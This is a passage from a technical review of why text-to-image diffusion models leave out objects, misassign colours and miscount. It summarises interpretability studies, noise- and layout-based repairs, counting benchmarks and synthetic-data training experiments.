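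The role of the template tokens is the least certain part of this account. When Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of the template tokens alone, the apple broke down early but no banana appeared. In the earlier test they had also replaced the image tokens' queries, keys and values, which may have supplied the banana. They accept that the image tokens and the prompt tokens hold part of the object's identity. The tests also provide little evidence about binding, since each prompt named a single object with no colour.

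Even so, the results are a warning about attention maps. In FLUX.2, all the prompt's tokens together received 1.6% of an image region's attention on average, or about 0.2% each. A faint map for "bench" therefore needn't mean that the denoiser is neglecting the bench, and a head with a sharp map may have little influence. Li and colleagues removed the 288 heads of Qwen-Image that attended most to the prompt, and its GenEval score fell only from 76.1 to 75.5. Removing 288 heads at random cut it to 51.3. (They left the first fifth of the denoising steps alone, when the prompt probably matters most.)

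The evidence that words compete comes largely from attention maps in U-Nets, so extending the claim to these newer models requires tests that change the computation. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 need separate consideration because their text encoders, CLIP and T5, use no chat template. Even in models with separate cross-attention layers, the maps don't show what the attention heads write into the image. *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Bae, Jo and colleagues, 2026) located concepts in components of that output and could remove a concept by deleting those components.

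### A signal that an object is missing

If text tokens take in information from the image, their vectors might reveal whether it contains the requested object. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*. They generated pictures with FLUX.1-dev from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book" and recorded the key vector of each object's token in all 1,368 attention heads. They checked the pictures with an object detector and a question-answering model, and kept only the cases on which both agreed. For each object, they used equal numbers of pictures with and without it, so that a classifier couldn't succeed by learning which objects often go missing.

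They then trained a linear probe for each head, which classifies the key as "missing" or "present" from a weighted sum of its entries. The best head reached 91.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. That figure is slightly inflated because it is the best of 1,368 heads, tested on only 168 examples, but 300 heads exceeded 80%, which luck can't explain. Heads in the first layers did little better than chance. The accurate ones were in the middle layers, where the text tokens already contain information from the image.

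The training examples came only from the middle denoising steps, where an estimate of the final image agreed with the finished picture about an object's presence 96.5% of the time. In the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, the two agreed only 41% of the time. When Baek and colleagues applied the probes to a whole run, the probes classified nearly every object as missing at first. In one example, the book became visible at the fourth step and the car at the fifth, and each object's estimated probability began to rise at the step when it became visible.

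### Adding the signal to bring the object back

One might expect a repair to push the keys toward "present". Baek and colleagues do the opposite. For each head they compute

δ = average key when missing − average key when present

θ = δ/‖δ‖

and during generation they shift the key of each requested object's token:

new key = key + α·σ·θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the keys along the direction θ. On FLUX.1-dev, α is 5, so the shift is five standard deviations. The method applies this shift in the 300 most accurate heads during the first 15 of 30 steps.

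The table gives the share of prompts whose pictures GenEval's detector accepted. The control runs used a random direction or reversed θ.

| Objects in the prompt | Unmodified | "Missing" direction | Random direction | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

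The direction of the shift clearly matters, since reversing it nearly eliminates correct pictures of five or six objects. But on six-object prompts, a random shift gained 12 points, compared with 22 for the chosen direction. So disturbing these keys apparently helps in itself, perhaps because it makes the object tokens stand out from the others.

A more specific test used 100 pictures in which FLUX.1-dev had left out an object. Shifting the missing object's token brought the object back in 70% of cases, compared with 14% for shifting the tokens of the objects already present. So most of the effect depends on which token is shifted, and the same prompt embeddings could produce the missing object once the denoiser processed them differently.

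It's less clear that the repair works by signalling that an object is missing. On two-object prompts, shifting the keys only in the middle steps, where the probes learned the signal, gave a score of 0.83, hardly better than no repair. Nearly all the gain came from the early steps, when every object counts as missing, including those that will appear anyway. The shift may simply strengthen the request for the object.

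Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium benefited less. With α at 7.5 and 100 of its 576 heads, its score on six-object prompts rose from 0.24 to 0.35. The probes were less accurate on this model and worked only on T5 tokens. CLIP tokens carried little information about whether an object was missing.

For attributes, the program shifts the tokens of both the object and its attribute, although the probes were trained only on objects. These are the automatic scores on T2I-CompBench.

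| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.792 → 0.801 | 0.500 → 0.582 | 0.642 → 0.704 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.796 → 0.805 | 0.582 → 0.612 | 0.731 → 0.748 |

Shape and texture improved noticeably on FLUX.1-dev, but colour barely changed on either model. This may be partly because the shift strengthens "green" without tying it to the bench. When Baek and colleagues shifted only the object tokens, FLUX.1-dev's colour score fell to 0.768. The method can also produce too many copies of an object, so it may turn an omission into a miscount.

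### Tracing a feature back to its sources

The omission signal shows that the text vectors change with the picture, but it doesn't explain why the denoiser produces one colour rather than another. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) try to trace how this happens inside FLUX.1 [schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that makes a picture in four steps.

Each block of the denoiser contains an attention layer, followed by a feed-forward network that processes one token at a time. A single unit in that network usually responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Mazur and colleagues therefore train a substitute called a transcoder. It takes the same input x and learns to give the same output, but through a much wider layer in which few units are active:

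z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training penalises activity in z, so most of its 49,152 entries are zero for any given token. Each entry is called a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning. One feature in the image part of the network is active on red regions, regardless of the object.

An attribution graph then shows where a feature's activity came from. Starting from the red feature, the program works backward and computes how much each earlier feature added to or subtracted from it. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target feature.

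Suppose that, for "a white stop sign", features active on "stop sign" contribute +6 to the red feature and features active on "white" contribute −2. (These numbers are invented and leave out constants.) The total is +4, so the red feature switches on. If the "stop sign" features contributed only +1, the total would be −1 and the red feature would stay off.

The real graphs are less complete. For image-side features, the named sources account for 46% of the target's score on average. Another 30% comes from errors, either because the transcoder imitates the original network imperfectly or because the program stopped before tracing every source. For text-side features, named sources account for 84%. The graphs cover 16 of the 57 blocks in FLUX.1. When Mazur and colleagues switched off single features in the original model, the ranking of the actual effects correlated with the graphs' predictions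 at 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the size limit they set for the graphs.

A graph is therefore best used to generate hypotheses. To test one, the researchers multiply a feature's activation by some number, finish the picture, and have people label it without telling them what changed. The factors are often extreme. A factor of −80 reverses the sign of the feature's contribution and makes it 80 times as large. The researchers chose their cases by exploration, after inspecting about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, so the cases don't show how common each mechanism is.

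### The prompt acts early

For 20 image features, Mazur and colleagues built a graph at each of the four steps and added up the contributions from text and image sources. The text's share fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last, and all 20 features followed this trend. In FLUX.1-dev, the share fell from 77.9% to 6.1%. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it fell only from 91.5% to 36.1%, so the text stays influential longer in that model.

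Intervening on the features confirmed that timing matters. In a test on 36 generated pictures of cats, suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures. Suppressing them during the last two steps did not remove the cat from any picture.

The falling share doesn't mean that the prompt's content is lost, because by the last step the image itself contains a cat and the denoiser can use that. But if the layout or a colour is wrong by then, the text has little influence left to correct it. This timing may explain why the method of Baek and colleagues needs the early steps.

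### A white stop sign that turns red

The clearest evidence that learned associations can override the prompt comes from objects that are usually red. In the graph for "a white stop sign", text features on the tokens "stop sign" add more to the red image feature than the features for "white" subtract from it, and the model usually draws a red sign.

Mazur and colleagues tested eight such prompts, including a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 seeds each. In one condition they suppressed only the target, the red image feature. In four others they also suppressed three text-side "companion" features, chosen in different ways. One person labelled the pictures without knowing the condition. The figures are percentages.

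| Companions suppressed with the target | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression at all | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| None, target only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt's tokens | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most different from a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active along with the target | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Chosen from the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

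The repair only weakens red, without adding white, black or blue, and the requested colour then appears in most pictures. For these prompts, the colour word must therefore have reached the denoiser in a usable form, but the association with red overrode it.

The table is weaker evidence for the graphs themselves. Choosing features that are often active along with the target worked almost as well, and the difference of 5.4 points is not statistically significant. The graph's companion features destroyed fewer objects, by 7.9 points, but the gap was only 2.5 points when a vision-language model labelled the same pictures. Of the roughly 33 pictures in which the graph's companion features destroyed the object, 30 came from one prompt, a blue strawberry on a white plate, which failed with all 30 seeds. The model may represent a strawberry and its redness so closely together that suppressing the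 redness removes the strawberry.

The graphs had a larger advantage on two other models, though only the vision-language model judged those pictures. Where FLUX.1-dev had drawn the usual colour, the graph's companion features corrected 81.9% of cases, compared with 62.7% for the frequently co-active features. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, but even the graph's companion features destroyed a third of the objects.

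These results leave open whether the association originates in the denoiser. The features on "stop sign" are in its early blocks and take T5's embedding of those words as input, and the graphs don't explain that embedding. It may already encode the colour red, much as CLIP's embedding of "sheep" seems to encode the usual colours of sheep.

Producing an unusual colour can require two changes at once. For "a red apple on a wooden table", suppressing the red features mostly gave a green apple, and amplifying the blue features alone had no visible effect. Only the two changes together produced a blue apple, which appeared in three of five pictures.

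### Colour leakage and rival animals

Moving a colour from one object to another is a different problem from making a stop sign red by default. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", Mazur and colleagues found a few red text features in the graph of the blue image feature, with contributions 10 to 100 times weaker than the main ones. When they amplified these features 30-fold on 16 similar prompts, the blue object turned red in 25% of pictures and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%.

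This experiment shows that red text features can recolour the wrong object if they are strong enough. It's weak evidence about ordinary leakage, because it enlarged a small contribution instead of removing one from a picture in which colours had already leaked. In two of the five apple-and-cup pictures examined, the red features were not in the graph.

The graphs also can't test the rival explanation, that the cup's region attends to the wrong word, because the program that builds them holds all attention weights at their values from the original run. A graph can show that information about red reached the cup's region, but not why that region attended to the source of that information.

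Some graphs contain signs of correct binding. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the sources of the red image feature include text features for "left". Swapping the two objects in the prompt replaces these with features for "right". These location features are active across the whole phrase about the red object, so the denoiser's text tokens record where it belongs. Amplifying the "right" features and reversing the "left" ones moved the red object to the right half in 85% of pictures.

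Features for one object can also inhibit features for another. Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and lowers the activity of cat features. On dog prompts, reversing this feature alone never produced a cat in 36 attempts. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 of 36 pictures but produced only one cat. Doing both replaced the dog with a cat in 36.1% of pictures. If the same feature is active for "a cat and a dog", it could contribute to neglect of the cat, but Mazur and colleagues tested only prompts that named one of the two animals.

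### Numbers without sharp values

The graphs may also explain miscounts. Mazur and colleagues looked for an image feature that tracks the number of objects, and found one that mostly distinguishes one object from several. It was about equally active for "three apples" and "five apples", and five times as active for five apples as for one.

The numbers are more distinct on the text side, but they still overlap. For "three apples", the feature for "three" was the main source, with some activity from "two" and "several". For "five apples", the features for "several" and every number from two to eight were active.

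To test these number features, the researchers used 16 prompts that asked for five objects. The unmodified model drew 5.31 on average. Amplifying the features for "three" lowered the average to 4.33, while amplifying those for "four", "five" and "seven" raised it to 5.49, 6.44 and 8.05. Features for larger numbers always produced more objects, but amplifying "five" moved the average away from five. Strengthening a number feature seems to push the count roughly up or down rather than set it to that number.

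If so, giving the number word more weight won't fix a miscount by itself. The averages come from one person's counts and don't show how many pictures had exactly five objects. The experiment also didn't test requests for more than ten objects.

### Requests that the text features contain and the picture ignores

In two further cases, the text features matched the prompt but the picture didn't. When Mazur and colleagues asked for scenes without a cat, such as "a room without a cat", the model drew a cat in more than 91% of pictures, even though a text feature for emptiness was active on the word "without". Amplifying that feature and related ones increased the share of pictures without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, while suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. The word "cat" evidently affected the image far more than "without" did.

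The other case was a bicycle with square wheels. The word "square" greatly weakened the text feature for roundness, but the wheels stayed round. Reversing that feature had no effect. Amplifying image-side features for angular shapes came closest, but it drew square outlines around round wheels.

Mazur and colleagues suggest that the text's influence fades before it can overcome what the image side has learned. This would explain why correct text features don't always produce a correct image. The stop sign turned white once the researchers weakened its usual colour, but nothing they tried produced square wheels. FLUX.1 may never have learned to draw square wheels, in which case changing its features would not produce them.

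## Repairs that change the starting noise or supply a layout

If the starting noise largely determines where objects go, some noise may lead to a layout with too little room for everything in the prompt. A program can search for better noise, correct the layout partway through generation, or give the model a layout in advance. Most of these repairs target miscounts, which attention losses with a single map per word can't detect.

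### Objects that land in the same place

*NumBench* includes a simple model of how limited space could cause a miscount. Suppose an image has M regions, each with room for one object, and n objects land in them independently and at random. Two objects in the same region merge and look like one. A given region stays empty with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, so the expected number of visible objects is

E[R] = M·(1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ)

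When n is much smaller than M, the expected shortfall is about n(n − 1)/(2M).

With 100 regions (an invented number) and a request for 20 objects, about 18.2 would be visible on average, a shortfall of 1.8. All 20 would stay separate in only 13% of pictures. With a request for 40, the shortfall would be 6.9, almost four times as large, because the number of pairs that can collide grows roughly with the square of the number of objects requested.

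Placement needn't be random, though. Let λ be the probability that the next object goes to an unused region, and let q = 1 − λ. The formula becomes

E[R] = (M/q)·(1 − (1 − q/M)ⁿ)

and the shortfall is about q times as large as before. If λ is 0.8, the request for 20 objects loses only 0.4 on average. In a perfect grid, every object has its own cell, so λ is 1 and nothing merges. The model therefore predicts that grids should give better counts than looser arrangements. It also predicts that enlarging a finished picture won't bring back merged objects.

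### How counts fall as requests grow

The benchmark has 640,000 prompts for 1 to 100 objects from 1,600 categories. Half the prompts name one category and half name two. Some give no layout, while others ask for a grid, a scene or a random arrangement. Half the prompts also contain terms such as "blurry" or "overlapping", which make the objects harder to count.

Three detectors count the objects, and the score is one minus the average relative error, with a minimum of zero. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs but the picture has five cats and no dogs, the error is two thirds for cats and one for dogs. The score is then 1/6, even though the total number of animals is right.

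The table lists the scores for two open models and two specialised methods. CountGen corrects the count during generation, and Bounded Attention is the masking method from *Be Yourself*.

| Method | One category, 1–25 | One category, 26–50 | One category, 76–100 | Two categories, 1–25 | Two categories, 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.076 | 0.445 | 0.038 |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.560 | 0.367 | 0.081 | 0.450 | 0.040 |
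| CountGen | 0.692 | 0.485 | 0.129 | 0.610 | 0.088 |
| Bounded Attention | 0.623 | 0.442 | 0.110 | 0.641 | 0.100 |

The five commercial systems, OpenAI's image generator, Gemini, Sora, Midjourney and Grok, were tested on 3,200 of the prompts. On single-category prompts, the best scored below 0.75 for 1 to 25 objects, and none scored above 0.16 for 76 to 100 objects. The OpenAI pictures date from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, so they don't represent OpenAI's current generator.

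These scores measure closeness, so they don't show how often a count is exact. If detection were perfect, a model that always drew 16 objects would average 0.18 on single-category requests for 76 to 100 objects, more than any of the nine systems scored. Counts of such crowded pictures are also unreliable. Agreement among three annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 for the smallest requests to 0.33 for the largest. *NumBench* therefore treats requests for more than 50 objects as a stress test.

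Prompts that asked for a grid averaged 0.45, compared with 0.31 for scenes and 0.32 for random arrangements. The collision model predicts this, but *NumBench* cautions that the result doesn't establish collisions as the sole cause. Grids may also lead to larger objects or plainer backgrounds, which detectors handle better. The comparison has no matching average for prompts without a layout, so it doesn't show that asking for a grid is better than giving no layout instruction. Collisions also can't explain pictures with too many objects.

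Ngo, Ngo and colleagues (2026) provide some separate support for the idea in *Learning to Generate Multiple Objects from Dense and Occluded Layouts*, reporting that overlapping objects in dense scenes collapse into indistinguishable structures.

Asking for a grid helps only if the model follows the request, so the word "grid" doesn't necessarily raise λ in the collision model. *Same Layout, Different Count* tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for 12, 20 and 30 objects, including prompts that specified the rows and columns. No wording gave the exact count in more than 6.9% of pictures.

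### Choosing noise that has worked before

The repair that takes the least compute is to reuse seeds that have already produced correct images. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, found that some seeds lead to much better layouts than others. When they asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for two objects, one seed tended to place them side by side across the centre, and 14 of 16 pictures were correct. Another seed often squeezed the objects into very small areas, and only three of 16 were correct.

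To find good seeds, researchers made 60 pictures with each of 100 seeds for every count from two to six, 30,000 pictures in all. A vision-language model, CogVLM2, counted the objects. For each number, the method generates new pictures using only the three most accurate seeds.

On new objects and backgrounds, this raised the share of correct counts from 37.5% to 43.0% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and from 34.3% to 40.3% on PixArt-α. Nearly all of the gain on Stable Diffusion 2.1 came from requests for three objects, where accuracy rose from 43.3% to 62.5%, and four, where it rose from 29.2% to 39.2%. The results for two, five and six objects each changed by about two pictures in 120. Some seeds favour a layout with four parts, which makes four objects easier to place, but there may be no seed with an equally helpful layout for five or six.

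Reliable seeds may also reduce neglect. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 23.4% on prompts that place one object relative to another, such as an apple on top of a hamburger. However, a picture fails that test if the apple is either missing or in the wrong place, and Li and colleagues don't separate the two.

### Adjusting the noise for each prompt

*InitNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) changes the starting noise to suit the prompt instead of relying on a list of seeds. It targets neglected objects and objects that blend together. Before generating the image, it computes two scores from Stable Diffusion's attention maps at the first denoising step. One is Attend-and-Excite's loss, which is high when some object has no region of strong attention.

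The other score measures whether two objects draw on the same parts of the image. The program finds the region where each object's word has the most weight and takes that region's self-attention map. It compares the two maps, A and B, with

conflict = Σ min(A, B) / Σ (A + B)

If each map adds up to one, identical maps have a conflict of 0.5 and maps that don't overlap have a conflict of 0. With two regions, for example, the maps (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) have a conflict of 0.35, which is above the limit of 0.3. If the second map were (0.2, 0.8) instead, the conflict would be 0.25 and the noise would pass.

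Noise that fails either test goes through an adjustment. The program computes

new noise = μ + σ·(original noise)

with μ starting at 0 and σ at 1, and changes both to lower the two scores. A penalty keeps the result close to ordinary random noise, because without it the denoiser can produce distorted pictures. After 50 unsuccessful updates the program draws fresh noise and tries again, up to five rounds in total. If no noise passes, it uses the best it has found.

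Twelve volunteers with experience in image processing compared InitNO with six other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They chose InitNO's picture 63% of the time, Attend-and-Excite's 14% and the unmodified model's 4%. As with Attend-and-Excite's user study, these preferences don't show how many pictures were correct. The main tests used prompts with two subjects and didn't include counting. Neither score takes into account the requested number of objects.

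InitNO doesn't eliminate neglect or blending. In *CoCoNO*, Sundaram, Pal and colleagues (2024) show cases where it leaves out a rabbit or gives a dolphin's fins to an animal with a turtle's face, although they chose these examples to introduce a competing method. InitNO also increases the time per picture from 8.3 to 18.9 seconds. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) reports a noise-refining method that is about four times as fast as InitNO, uses a third of the memory and scores better on nearly every automatic measure.

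Other methods set more of the layout in the starting noise. *Golden RPG* (2026) biases each half of the noise toward a different part of the prompt, so that each object starts in its own area. This improves scores for spatial layout more than scores for the overall match between picture and prompt.

*Mitigating Noise-Induced Layout Priors for Object Counting in Diffusion Models* (Gu et al., 2026) proposes adjusting both the noise and the early cross-attention, on the grounds that early cross-attention carries the noise's layout into the later steps. The method is designed to correct counts, so any effect on neglect is incidental. The count-aware noise in *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) has a similar purpose.

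### Counting before the picture is finished

Changing the starting noise can't guarantee the right number of objects, so some methods check the image while it is forming. *Counting Guidance for High Fidelity Text to Image Synthesis* does this with a separate counting network. At each step, it uses the network's gradients to adjust the denoiser's noise estimate and bring the count closer to the number requested. If the prompt names several kinds of object, it uses attention maps to make a mask for each kind.

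CountGen, which Binyamin and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses features inside SDXL's denoiser to separate and count the objects partway through generation. If an object is missing, a small additional network predicts a place and shape for it, and CountGen guides SDXL toward the corrected layout.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *CountDiffusion*, count objects in a rough preview instead. Their method works as follows:

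1. The program runs the early denoising steps, saves the latents, and jumps to an estimate of the finished picture in a single step. The estimate looks poor, but in one example it already showed the number and position of the objects after about 15 of 40 steps.
2. Grounded SAM, a system that detects and outlines objects, counts them. If there are too many, the program selects an object to remove. If there are too few, it selects empty areas.
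3. The program starts again from the same noise. It changes the latent to lower the object's attention in the regions where one should disappear, or to raise it where one should appear. Outside those regions, it restores the saved latents to preserve the rest of the picture.
4. After the correction stage, the model finishes the picture in the ordinary way.

When several kinds of object need correction, their losses can interfere with one another, so the program corrects each kind separately, starting from the same noise, and averages the resulting latents.

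The table shows the percentage of pictures with exactly the right number of every kind of object. Each mixed prompt specifies two or three kinds, with one to three objects of each.

| Method | Model | Counts requested | Before | After | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountGen | SDXL | Up to 10 | 29 | 48 | People |
| CountGen | SDXL | 2–10 | 34 | 51 | Grounded SAM |
| CountDiffusion | SDXL | 2–10 | 34 | 59 | Grounded SAM |
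| CountDiffusion | PixArt-Σ | 2–10 | 40 | 60 | Grounded SAM |
| CountDiffusion | SDXL | Mixed | 5 | 31 | Grounded SAM |
| CountDiffusion | PixArt-Σ | Mixed | 23 | 43 | Grounded SAM |

CountGen's gain is similar whether people or a detector do the counting. CountDiffusion's figures are less certain because Grounded SAM both guides the corrections and grades the results. If the prompt asks for six apples and Grounded SAM counts a blurred shape as the sixth, the program stops correcting and the picture is graded as correct. This probably also favours CountDiffusion in the comparison with CountGen. Handling prompts that mix kinds of object is still an advance, since Li, Wan and colleagues describe CountGen as limited to one kind, although *NumBench* reports scores for CountGen on two-category prompts. CountDiffusion still has difficulty with large numbers.

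Two methods from 2025 use attention without a separate detector. CountCluster groups the object's cross-attention map into clusters in the early steps, when the number of objects is largely fixed. *CountSteer* (Boo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the finding that a model's internal signals differ between correct and incorrect counts. It steers the output of cross-attention during generation, which improved accuracy by about 4%. That is much less than CountGen's gain, but CountSteer needs no planned layout.

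Zafar and colleagues (2026) return to using an outside detector. They optimise the count using its feedback and test the method on requests for up to 25 objects. This range is wider than those of the other count-correction methods, but the detector's errors will also affect the optimisation.

### What the repairs cost

Generating extra pictures is the simplest alternative to all these methods. It works well for small numbers of objects if someone can pick out the correct picture. Six independent attempts would give Stable Diffusion 2.1 about a two-thirds chance of drawing six objects at least once. The approach rarely works for larger numbers. In the tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with more than ten objects, taking the best of four samples gave an exact count at most 6.2% of the time.

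Layout methods reduce quality and variety more than reliable seeds do. Li and colleagues compared reliable seeds with three methods that use a language model to plan the picture. In LLM-grounded Diffusion, the language model draws a box for each object. MultiDiffusion received the same boxes, and Ranni makes its own plan. The last two columns show results for the counting prompts. Diversity is the share of a varied reference set that falls within the range of the method's pictures.

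| Method | Correct count (%) | Correct positions (%) | Aesthetic score | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 37.5 | 17.8 | 5.19 | 76.7 |
| Reliable seeds | 43.0 | 23.4 | 5.23 | 73.9 |
| LLM-grounded Diffusion | 35.8 | 51.9 | 4.65 | 49.4 |
| MultiDiffusion | 29.2 | 51.4 | 4.40 | 36.2 |
| Ranni | 50.7 | 35.5 | 4.43 | 46.6 |

The boxes nearly tripled the share of correct positions but didn't improve the counts. The comparison is partly uneven because LLM-grounded Diffusion and MultiDiffusion used a lower-resolution version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. But a box only specifies where an object should be, and Li, Wan and colleagues observe that models given boxes may still draw more of the same object in the background.

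Boxes help much more when the prompt asks for many objects and the model has been trained to use boxes. Given boxes in a regular grid for 12 to 30 objects, the layout models GLIGEN and InstanceAssemble drew the exact number in 46% and 68% of pictures respectively, as counted by people. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium did so in 4% from the prompt alone. The two layout models required extra training, so they are not strictly inference-time repairs.

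A planner can also make a good picture worse. *Golden RPG* relies on a language model to divide the prompt, so any mistake in the division carries through to the picture. For "two boys playing chess", separate regions can produce two halves that don't belong to the same scene. Dahary, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Be Decisive* that an imposed layout often conflicts with the one already suggested by the noise. A supplied layout may therefore work better if the program changes the noise to match it.

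### Why a layout doesn't teach the number

When a user asks for "twelve mugs", a planner can draw twelve boxes, or a program can prepare a grid with twelve cells. The layout supplies the count, so the denoiser only has to draw a mug in each box or cell. If the planner drew ten boxes by mistake, the image would probably contain ten mugs.

*Same Layout, Different Count* placed a grid for one number of objects in the starting latent and prompted for a different number. The models usually generated the number set by the grid. The grid does not change the denoiser's weights, so it does not make the model any better at generating twelve mugs from the prompt alone.

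## The view that training never taught the model to combine concepts

A denoiser can learn what "twelve mugs" should look like only from its training pictures and the loss that scores its attempts on them. Some researchers therefore look for the cause of all three failures in training. On this view, the training pictures included too few combinations of objects, colours and numbers, or the loss didn't reward the model for getting them right. Mixed embeddings, overlapping attention maps and unlucky starting noise would be symptoms of these problems.

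Both parts of the claim are plausible. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of object and ten colours. That makes 10,000 coloured objects and about 50 million pairs of them, so many pairs will be rare or absent even in a very large training set. The standard training loss also has no term for the number of mugs or for which object is green.

The claim is hard to test on Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, because researchers can't control which combinations those models saw. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) instead trained diffusion models on synthetic pictures of geometric objects. It noted that existing models combine some concepts in new ways but fail unpredictably on others that seem no harder. Most studies of this kind put a single object in each picture, so they couldn't test counting or whether a model gives a colour to the right object.

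### Scenes with known contents

Jeong and colleagues built a generator of training pictures, MOSAIC, to study several objects at once. It renders simple 3D scenes from above, with no object hiding another, in three sets:

- Attribution: a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives 100 combinations.
- Spatial relations: a brown sphere with a second sphere in one of ten directions from it.
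- Counting: one to ten spheres.

They trained small latent diffusion models from scratch, each with about 90 million parameters. Some used a U-Net and others used a diffusion transformer adapted from Stable Diffusion 3. In the main experiments the models received no text, so CLIP's causal mask and padding can't explain their errors. Instead, a list of zeros with a single 1 marked the requested colour, direction or number, and a small network trained alongside the denoiser turned the list into a vector. Classifiers with almost perfect accuracy on real scenes checked 50 generated pictures per request.

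### Crowded scenes and rare numbers

In LAION-2B, a large collection of web pictures and captions, some numbers appear much more often than others, and Stable Diffusion 3 counts more accurately when the number is a common one. To test whether rarity causes the errors, Jeong and colleagues compared balanced training sets with skewed ones, in which the most common value appeared 7.5 times as often as the rarest.

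Rarity had little effect on colours and directions. With two objects in the scene, accuracy stayed above 90% for training sets of 2,000 to 100,000 pictures, whether balanced or skewed. Counting accuracy varied more with the size of the training set. Models trained on 2,000 pictures counted almost perfectly, but only because they reproduced training pictures. Accuracy dropped sharply at 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, which were too many to memorise but too few to learn from. It recovered at 100,000, where the U-Net reached 96.2% on balanced data. The drop occurred even with balanced data, and skewed data made it worse. Jeong and colleagues conclude that imbalance has a limited effect and that dataset size matters more.

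Counting scenes also contain up to ten objects, while the others contain two. When Jeong and colleagues added objects to the other scenes, up to ten in total, accuracy with 10,000 training pictures fell for colours and directions too, though less than for counting. After training on the balanced counting set of that size, the U-Net got every request for one object right but only 44% of requests for ten. Rarity can't explain that gap, because the set had as many pictures of ten spheres as of one. The pattern in Stable Diffusion 3 may therefore arise partly because large numbers are rarer in captions and harder to draw.

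### When more training makes counting worse

With 10,000 training pictures, counting accuracy peaked early and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. The models increasingly drew too few objects, starting with the largest numbers, though the pictures stayed sharp. Colour and direction accuracy didn't decline in this way. This is the most direct evidence that a model can improve on the ordinary training objective while following the prompt less accurately. Overfitting is part of the explanation, since the loss on unseen pictures rose.

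The vectors for different numbers also became hard to tell apart in the small network that encoded the request, though they stayed distinct with 100,000 pictures. Counting still collapsed when Jeong and colleagues substituted a frozen encoder that they had trained separately to distinguish the numbers, so in these models, at least, the fault in the encoder was a symptom rather than the cause of the miscounts.

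A different kind of training picture did prevent the collapse. In the grid version of MOSAIC, ten sectors surround the centre of the scene and are filled in a fixed order, so a single object always goes in the first sector, two objects in the first two, and so on. Counting improved at every dataset size. In a repeat of the experiment with cars on textured backgrounds, a larger model and CLIP text embeddings, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 99.2% with 10,000 pictures and from 87.2% to 99.8% with 100,000.

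Jeong and colleagues infer that a simple spatial structure makes counting much easier to learn. But the grid also changes the task, because "seven" now always means the same seven sectors. The model can therefore learn ten fixed patterns without learning to place seven objects freely. The grid gives each object a separate place, as a planner's boxes do at generation time, so the model doesn't have to find one.

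### Withholding combinations

Jeong and colleagues tested whether the models could recombine what they knew. They arranged the values in a ten-by-ten table, such as colours against numbers, and removed some of its diagonals from training, so that every colour and number still appeared but some pairings never did. Accuracy on the missing pairings fell as more diagonals were removed. Larger datasets raised accuracy but didn't stop the decline, and longer training didn't help.

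The models did best at colours on two objects, worse at counts, and worst at spatial relations. A purple object tended to come out red or blue, and counts were usually off by one, so the models had learned something about both colour and number. Errors in direction showed no clear pattern.

A more varied version paired ten kinds of object, including dogs, benches and laptops. For pairs that never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one of the two objects or replaced the second with a wrong one. The researchers produced this object neglect by changing only the training data.

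Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, ran a similar test with simple shapes and a transformer with about 22 million parameters. They trained the model on 25%, 50% or 75% of the combinations of two properties and tested it on the rest. The table gives the percentage correct on unseen combinations, averaged over six training runs.

| Properties combined | Property scored | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
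|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Colour and count | Colour | 79.9 | 96.1 | 99.9 |
| Colour and count | Count | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Shape and count | Count | 69.6 | 83.7 | 46.4 |
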